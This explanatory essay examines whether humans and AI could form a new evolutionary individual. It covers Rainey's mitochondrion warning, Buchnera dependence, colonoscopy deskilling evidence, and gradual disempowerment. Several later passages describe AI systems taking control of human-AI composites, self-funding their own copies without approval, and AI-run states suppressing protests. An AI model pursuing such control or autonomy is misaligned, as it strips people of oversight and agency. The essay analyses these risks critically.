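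The experiment shows that an outside rule can make selection among groups outweigh selection within them. It does not show that the members come to need each other or would stay together without the rule. Rainey expects both, based on mathematical models in which the two strains evolved interactions that kept the mixture stable even after the modellers removed the scaffold. He expects something similar for people and AI. At first only the AI would depend fully on its partner, but selection on the pairs would soon make the human dependent too, and the law would become unnecessary.

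One objection is that people have always depended on tools such as hammers, improving them and passing on the designs. Rainey replies that a hammer can hardly respond to its user, whereas AI can learn from a person and immediately influence that person's behaviour, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. But this adaptation is learning within a lifetime, while selection on the human-AI pairs acts over human generations. The ten generations in the calculation above would take more than two centuries. If humans become dependent on AI quickly, habit and economics will probably be the cause.

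In 2023, Rainey worried mainly that a state or a religious group, for example, might tamper with the copying of the inherited software to steer people towards its own goals. The institute's press release, distributed by the German science news service idw, described only such malicious uses as frightening.

The journal issue's editors placed the paper in the more speculative part of their collection. In their introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, they ask how anyone can assess guesses about a higher-level organism that may not exist or may only be starting to emerge.

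### One AI embedded everywhere

In September 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, published an opinion article in the journal PNAS. The article describes a single diffuse AI that extends through human networks worldwide, instead of separate AI systems passed on within families. This AI does not replicate, but it persists, learns from people and probably modifies its own code in response. Economic competition could help produce such a system without anyone designing the whole. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the article's opening paragraphs.

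According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg think the early signs are visible. AI systems influence people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, and AI in turn changes how they behave. As people rely on AI for memory, decisions and coordination, they may find it harder to manage without it.

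Humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). In such an entity, AI would handle information and humans would supply reproduction and energy.

The signs that Rainey and Hochberg list are evidence of influence and growing dependence. A new evolutionary individual would also have to reproduce, and it is hard to see how a composite of humans and AI could. If one AI serves everyone, there is only one composite, so there are no differences between composites for natural selection to act on. Bownds reads the article as suggesting that cultures, each combined with its own AI, could compete with one another. That would provide several composites, but Rainey had earlier pointed out that societies do not leave offspring societies like themselves.

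### Three routes to a new individual

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* addresses the problem of reproduction. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new component itself instead of joining with an outsider. Humans made AI, whereas the ancestors of mitochondria came from outside the host lineage.

Most things a lineage produces never lead to a new individual. Duplicated genes remain parts of the same organism, and tools and language change how people live but still depend on people to maintain them. Transmissible cancers are a rare exception. Some tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have escaped the animals they began in and now spread between animals as evolving lineages. These tumours remain harmful to their hosts, but experiments with microbes suggest that, in the right conditions, mutant cells that exploit a simple group can also help it reproduce,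 much as eggs and sperm do for an animal.

Rainey then sets out three ways in which AI might become part of a new individual.

| Route | How the AI continues | What reproduces | Could a new individual result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that does not replicate | It persists and changes through retraining | Humans only | Not without some further change |
| 2. AI that replicates | It produces varying copies, on which selection acts | Humans and AI, separately at first | Yes, if their reproduction becomes linked |
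| 3. AI as part of human development | Parents pass it to their children | The human–AI pair | Yes, and this is the clearest candidate |

Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, broadly fit the first route. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements carry over into later versions, but the models do not reproduce independently. They could still affect human evolution by changing how people communicate and make decisions, which could influence who has more children. That would alter selection on humans without making humans and AI a single evolutionary unit.

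The AI that Rainey and Hochberg described in 2025 also belongs to this route. Rainey now treats such systems as scaffolds that might help start a transition, and largely does not consider them full individuals as long as the human-AI composite does not reproduce. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only together with a particular AI system.

On the second route, AI systems would form evolving lineages of their own. Humans and AI would start out separate, like an insect and a free-living bacterium, and could become tied together if cooperation benefited both. But their interests might diverge, so the partnership would need some way to punish cheats or choose better partners. Rainey acknowledges that it would be hard to decide what counts as reproduction in something people also design.

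The third route is the inheritance scheme from 2023. Rainey considers it the clearest candidate because copying the parents' AI for each child gives the human-AI pair a line of descent from the start. An inherited AI would be part of how each new person develops and would carry information from that person's parents. A beaver's dam can also outlast its builder, but it usually remains part of the young beavers' surroundings.

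Parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, but no institution ensures that a child's AI resembles the one its parents use. Rainey's paper sets out the conditions under which biologists could recognise a transition. It "does not predict" one, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

Companies may come closer to meeting those conditions than families do. They differ and compete, but they do not normally have offspring. Suppose a company stores its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system that can be moved elsewhere. A copy could then start a similar company with new staff, and competition would favour the systems that did this most reliably. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

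This is the most plausible part of the argument, because it requires no law about children's devices and a new company can form within months. The people in these companies would lose some autonomy without any change in their genes. But they would be replaceable, since each new company recruits its own staff.

### Why the mitochondrion matters to the warning

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns about what would happen to humans inside a new individual. In every known transition, he writes, the parts gradually lost autonomy. The first complex cells arose from a bacterium and an archaeon, a member of another major group of single-celled microbes. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genome and came under the control of the nucleus.

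Selection on a human–AI composite would favour whatever made it successful, regardless of which part had created the other. If AI were better at coordinating the whole, it could take control, and humans could end up in "an essential but subordinate role", as mitochondria did.

In 2023, Rainey had drawn the comparison the other way round, with the inherited AI as the counterpart of the mitochondrion. He suggested that the AI might work best if it came from only one parent, because mitochondria from two parents would probably conflict. His model for the human future is the mitochondrion rather than *Buchnera*. The 2023 paper mentions the inherited bacteria of insects only in an aside about the human microbiome, where he cites them and their hosts as pairs that evolve as units.

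The outcome for humans looks worse if they are compared to *Buchnera* rather than to mitochondria. Both are subordinate to their hosts, but hosts have almost never lost their mitochondria, whereas some aphids have replaced *Buchnera*. Humans in *Buchnera*'s position could first lose their autonomy and later be replaced, once something else could do their job. Rainey calls the human role essential in his warning, which leaves out this second danger.

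The mitochondrion example also obscures how autonomy can be lost without a completed merger. *Buchnera* lost most of its genes while keeping some evolutionary interests of its own, and genetic drift caused much of the loss. By analogy, humans might become unable to manage without AI even if the two never formed a new individual. Rainey's conditions therefore test for only one kind of outcome, and people could lose a great deal without meeting them.

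Neither model includes the reversal Rainey fears, in which a lineage creates a partner and ends up under its control. In both complex cells and aphids, the host has most of the control. Rainey bases his claim that humans could lose control to something they made on the general logic of selection, which gives the maker no special protection. That logic seems sound if selection acts on the composite of humans and AI, but it does not show that AI would be the part to take control.

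### Merger as something to accept or pursue

Hochberg described the prospect more calmly in the 2025 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, calling such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He pointed out that many earlier transitions had reduced the autonomy of the parts but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation.

Rainey and Hochberg describe the same loss of autonomy and differ mainly in how they judge it. But the stability Hochberg mentions belongs to the merged whole, and the success of complex cells does not show that the ancestors of mitochondria gained by becoming part of them. Someone who asks whether a merger with AI would be threatening presumably wants to know what would happen to the humans in it.

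According to the Santa Fe Institute, Rainey and Hochberg find it difficult to predict whether the transition would be adaptive. They want people to steer it towards cooperation while preserving human agency. These aims may conflict. If the parts lose autonomy in every transition, as Rainey argues, the surest way to preserve human agency may be to stop short of a transition.

Zybailov, Kosovsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* that integration with AI is crucial for civilisation to survive threats such as climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. They expect this integration to begin as a form of symbiosis or domestication, depending on how quickly AI systems become autonomous and develop something like a survival instinct.

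For Zybailov and colleagues, the closest parallel to endosymbiosis is the brain–computer interface, a device that lets a brain communicate directly with a machine. Paralysed people have used such devices to regain movement or control a cursor. Zybailov and colleagues compare using one to a cell acquiring mitochondria, which they describe as a kind of biological technology that gave the cell more energy. In their version, humans are the host and AI is the useful newcomer, which reverses the roles in Rainey's warning.

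The review does consider some of the dangers, noting that the rise of complex cells drove other forms of life extinct, that AI could be used for oppression, and that partnerships between humans and AI could be unequal. But its main examples of how AI might help civilisation survive, such as better climate planning and responses to disease, are reasons to use AI and do not explain why people would have to merge with it. Zybailov and colleagues disclose that they used ChatGPT to help select and analyse their sources.

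A stronger argument for merger is that the alternatives would not last. If AI becomes very capable, organisations that give it more freedom may outcompete those that keep it as a tool or shut it away. Humans would then keep their influence only if AI could not function without them. Advocates cite mitochondria as proof that two very different partners can stay together because they depend on each other.

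Mutual need stabilises a partnership, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker partner's place, as the replacement of *Buchnera* shows. To rely on this strategy, people would have to ensure that AI continued to need humans in particular, even when a substitute became cheaper or more effective. They would also have to maintain that need despite the same competition that made the other arrangements unstable.

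### A new individual without a shared mind

Detailed published criticism of Rainey and Hochberg's argument is hard to find. Shi presents the most developed scholarly response, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), as a supplement to their argument rather than a criticism. Shi argues that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one.

An evolutionary individual is a unit on which selection can act. A cognitive individual, in Shi's sense, is an integrated system that can maintain and revise its picture of the world. Either can exist without the other. For example, an aphid and its *Buchnera* share an evolutionary fate but no thoughts. A person might also think in close partnership with an AI that their children will not inherit.

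Shi distinguishes five levels at which a person and an AI system can be integrated.

| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The user's habits of thought would stay the same without the AI | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI organises or retrieves information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common today |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Over repeated interactions, what each does next regularly depends on the other | Emerging |
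| Partial informational integration | Shared records make the pair's future behaviour depend on their history together | Possible in AI agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise a record of events and use it in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

Dependence alone does not put a pair at the highest level. A driver may depend on a navigation system that is still only an external aid. To show full integration, researchers would need evidence that a person's recollections change the AI's record, and that what the AI retrieves changes how the person later remembers or reasons. The shared content would also have to carry over between tasks such as planning, language and emotional judgement, and the person would still have to be able to correct it.

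Shi is most concerned about the intermediate levels, where people may mistake a system for a mere tool or a genuine partner. An error in a lasting record could affect someone's later decisions and even how they describe themselves. Shi therefore wants users to be able to reject, reinterpret or delete what an AI has stored, and people and institutions to remain responsible for decisions.

The distinction shows a limit of the comparison with mitochondria, which have no judgement to lose. Humans could become a subordinate part of an evolutionary individual while each person still thought independently. They could also hand over much of their judgement to AI without any new evolutionary individual forming, and this could happen within a single lifetime. Rainey's conditions would identify only the first outcome.

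Researchers are still working out what would count as evidence of a transition. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* initiative lists how to tell whether a new system of inheritance or individuality is emerging as one of its main topics. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology has announced a workshop in Plön in November 2026, where participants will discuss Rainey's proposal.

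## Where the comparison with humans holds and where it fails

Whether humans could end up like *Buchnera* or a mitochondrion depends on what causes the loss of abilities, how fast it happens and whether anyone can reverse it. It also depends on whether humans and AI share a reproductive fate, who controls reproduction, and whether the stronger partner needs the weaker one. The comparison holds much better on some of these points than on others.

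### What humans could lose

*Buchnera* lost genes, but people are unlikely to lose any by using AI, at least for a very long time. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so half a century of heavy AI use would cover only two generations. Humans also mix their parents' genes in every generation, so Muller's ratchet cannot damage most of the human genome the way it damaged *Buchnera*'s.

People could lose skills and institutions much sooner. A skill fades in people who stop practising it, and disappears from a community that stops teaching it. An institution such as a court, a trade union or a parliament lets many people act together, but it can lose its power even if its members keep all their skills.

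Just as *Buchnera* could safely lose genes that the aphid made unnecessary, people can lose a skill without harm as long as an AI system does the task for them. But *Buchnera* also lost genes that were still useful, through genetic drift, whereas people and employers can choose which skills to keep.

People can give up a skill too early. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms and individuals may stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over, which leaves them with fewer trained people and a greater need for AI. Bacteria have no equivalent, since mutations occur regardless of what a host will later supply.

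Humans have long depended on technology. Högberg (2026), in *Becoming human in the age of AI*, calls humans obligatory tool users and points to stone tools from about 3.3 million years ago. He argues that the human brain is flexible enough to adapt to AI as it adapted to earlier technologies, but leaves open whether people will gain new mental strengths or only pass new dependencies on to later generations. Most members of a Stone Age band could probably make a stone tool, but few people could build or run a large AI system, so people who depend on AI also depend on whoever controls it.

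### Doctors working without AI

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

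Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all of them, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

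The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk found the result surprising, and mentions earlier evidence that aviation professionals also rely too much on automation.

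Other changes could explain at least part of the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors who hurry may miss more adenomas, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and thinks that differences between the two patient groups probably remained after the statistical adjustments.

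In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, something else may have lowered the rates both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skills had already declined. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

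A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

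| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped.

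But the Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, a rise to about 31 per cent, or anything in between. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

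Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls this reassuring, though doctors might have improved over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but it studied only six.

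Together, these studies make a short-term loss of skill plausible but provide no good evidence of permanent loss. They also cover professions in which many people still work without AI. A profession in which everyone works with AI could have much more trouble recovering lost skills.

It may also matter little whether doctors keep the skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) said that if AI helps to find more cancers, patients may not care how well doctors perform without it. The expert also said that a biased system could repeat the same mistake on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. Supervisors need some skill of their own to do this.

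### How fast people could lose skills and regain them

If the Polish decline was real, it took at most a few months, whereas *Buchnera*'s gene losses took far longer. Human losses could happen faster because people can stop practising or teaching a skill without any change in their genes.

People can also recover lost abilities much more easily. Unlike *Buchnera*, which cannot replace its lost genes, a hospital whose doctors have lost a skill can bring in a teacher from another hospital. Books and recordings also preserve knowledge that nobody currently uses.

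Records cannot replace practice. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that found it takes 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate. At ten examinations a week, a trainee would need about a year to do 500. Training also requires equipment, patients and preferably a supervisor. If a profession stopped training people today, its last experienced members would retire within about 40 years. Their successors could still learn from the records but would have to repeat many old mistakes.

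Competition could make such a loss last even if people knew how to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that give AI more control. A company that retrained its staff to work without AI would then pay for the training and fall behind its competitors.

The loss would be hardest to reverse if people could no longer make collective decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that uses AI to predict and stop protests before they have any effect, and whose laws are too complex for citizens to understand without AI. People in such a state might still know how to run their own affairs but have no way to regain control. Whether a loss becomes permanent therefore depends more on institutions than on individual skills.

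### Separate reproduction

*Buchnera* and the aphid largely depend on each other to reproduce, but humans and AI do not. People have children without AI, and developers copy AI systems whether or not their users have children. Rainey's inheritance scheme would change this, but no country has adopted it.

The two cases also differ in who controls reproduction. The aphid largely determines how many *Buchnera* it carries, but no AI system decides how many children people have. People decide how many copies of an AI system to make and when to shut them down, so in this respect humans are currently closer to the aphid than to its bacteria.

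Humans and AI systems reproduce separately, which makes a biological merger less likely but also removes a form of protection. An aphid that starved its *Buchnera* would have few offspring, so selection favours aphids that maintain their bacteria. Selection would not remove an AI system that harmed its users in the same way, because the system can spread without their having children. In Lynch and colleagues' model, symbionts that move between hosts are likewise more likely to evolve to exploit them.

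Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive idea often declined, and the idea with it. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it.

AI companies currently have another reason to treat people well because they need paying customers. This gives people influence as long as they have money to spend, and most people get that money by working.

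### What an AI economy would need from people

The aphid needs the essential amino acids that *Buchnera* makes, which protects the bacterium even though it has lost most of its genes. The most important difference between the two cases is that an economy run by AI might need nothing comparable from humans.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on this possibility. They call the process gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power or deceiving anyone. They argue that economies and states now serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function.

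In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Businesses pay people to produce things, and people decide what businesses produce next by how they spend their wages. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would fall, and consumers would have less influence over production.

States also depend on people, including taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such a state can keep the loyalty of the army and the elite by sharing the income with them. A state that also had automated police and soldiers would depend on even fewer people.

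The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby for weaker regulation, which would let them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making AI systems follow instructions would prevent this, because each system might do exactly what its owner asked while the economy served most people less and less.

Human disempowerment by AI could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people might become richer while losing influence. If the economy grew tenfold while the share people control fell from 100 to 20 per cent, people would have twice as many resources as before, but AI systems would direct the other 80 per cent of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

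Humans could lose their economic role in two of the ways that insect symbionts lose theirs. They could be replaced, if AI took over their labour, or no longer be needed, if the economy were directed towards other goals and stopped producing for them. But an aphid that no longer needed *Buchnera* would gain nothing by feeding it, whereas people can own AI systems and write laws that require those systems to serve human interests, so the economy could still exist to serve people even if it did not need their work.

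Norway is a more encouraging example of a rentier state. It was already a well-established democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive a new source of state income if they are strong enough beforehand. But Norway still depends on its citizens for taxes and most work, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed almost none of its citizens.

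### Replies to the argument

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a chain of events in which companies widely adopt capable AI, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. Nobody has to intend this outcome. The paper therefore places much of the remedy late in the chain, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs.

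Redistribution could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could also deepen the imbalance between citizens and the state. If the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, which would no longer depend on their work or taxes. The payments would be safe only as long as citizens had some other way to hold the government to account. Giving people shares in AI companies might help more, because shareholders can vote and collect profits without working, though a state could still confiscate the shares.

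*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for both assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A gradual process gives people more chances to respond than a sudden one, and a shortage of electricity, a financial crisis or a political decision could halt it for years.

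An interruption would not necessarily defeat the argument, however, because the pressure to replace people would return if AI eventually became cheaper and better than them at almost every task. The argument is weaker if some kinds of human work remain necessary, or if voters protect their influence before they lose the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could become unnecessary, but not how likely this is.

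### AI as the dependent partner

For now, AI depends on people much more than people depend on AI. The dependence is obligate for AI, because people make the chips, run the power stations, repair the data centres and copy the software, and the data centres would soon lose power if every person disappeared. If every AI system disappeared tomorrow, the disruption would be serious, but humanity would survive as it did before AI.

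In this version of the comparison, AI is in *Buchnera*'s position and humans are in the aphid's. The comparison fits today's dependence reasonably well but is a poor guide to the future. *Buchnera* has kept losing genes and cannot acquire new ones, while developers keep giving AI systems new abilities. AI could therefore become less dependent on people while people become more dependent on AI.

One sign of this would be AI systems that could obtain electricity, make replacement parts and repair their own equipment without human labour. Another would be systems that made and paid for their own copies without human approval. Evidence that AI depended on only a small group of specialists would also matter. Those specialists could still bargain with whoever controlled it, but everyone else would have lost that form of influence.

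Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. These measures would show a loss of human influence better than measures of general prosperity, which could increase even as people lost control.

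Wages could be especially misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do every task. Several years of rising pay would therefore not show that workers were still secure. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would be more informative, although it would not show who controlled the AI. People who owned the systems might have a great deal of power without working.

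### Alive but without control

If AI systems eventually ran the economy and government and provided everyone with food, housing and medical care, humanity would persist as a lineage as long as people kept having children. It is harder to say whether people would still be partners to those systems.

People would still have their own interests and might still decide when to have children, so by those criteria they would remain a distinct party. But they would no longer maintain themselves, and the AI economy would not need anything they did. The biological criteria were not designed for beings that can plan and object to their treatment, so a person could count as a distinct party while having no say in anything important.

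In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system they live in. Their milder comparison is with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have relatively little influence within modern states, although modern technology has helped their artists produce and share new work. A human culture could likewise flourish among people while AI systems determined most of what happened in the wider world. This comparison is incomplete because Indigenous people can still vote, own property and organise politically.

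The definition of an existential catastrophe determines whether a comfortable future without human control would count as one. Two philosophers have offered influential definitions. In 2002, Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction, but also catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent tyranny.

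Bostrom's definition is more compatible with a future that belongs mainly to AI, since AI systems could themselves count as intelligent life originating on Earth. If they flourished, the potential of such life might not be lost even if humans had no control. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Ord's work, focus on humans. They argue that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if it left people no worse off than today, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen goals.

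Someone could reply that a secure and good life is enough. Most people today have little influence over their government or the world economy, and all rely on strangers for food and medicine, yet many live well. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture with AI in most roles is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and that an AI-run state might have less crime and better public services. If people were healthy, safe and free to pursue what they enjoyed, they might not miss control that few of them had individually before.

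Such a life would be hard to make secure. A child depends on adults, but relatives and courts can intervene if those adults neglect the child. If AI systems controlled every institution, people might have nobody to appeal to when their care got worse. They would also lack the protection that *Buchnera* gets from the aphid's need for amino acids. People would then be treated well only as long as the AI systems' goals remained favourable to them.

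Even guaranteed care would not settle the disagreement. Suppose that ten billion people could live comfortably for a million years but could never change how AI systems governed them. Someone who cared only about the quality of those lives might consider this an excellent outcome. Under Ord's definition, it could still be a catastrophe if it permanently closed off much better futures. The case would be different if people had chosen the arrangement and could end it, because they could still pursue those futures.
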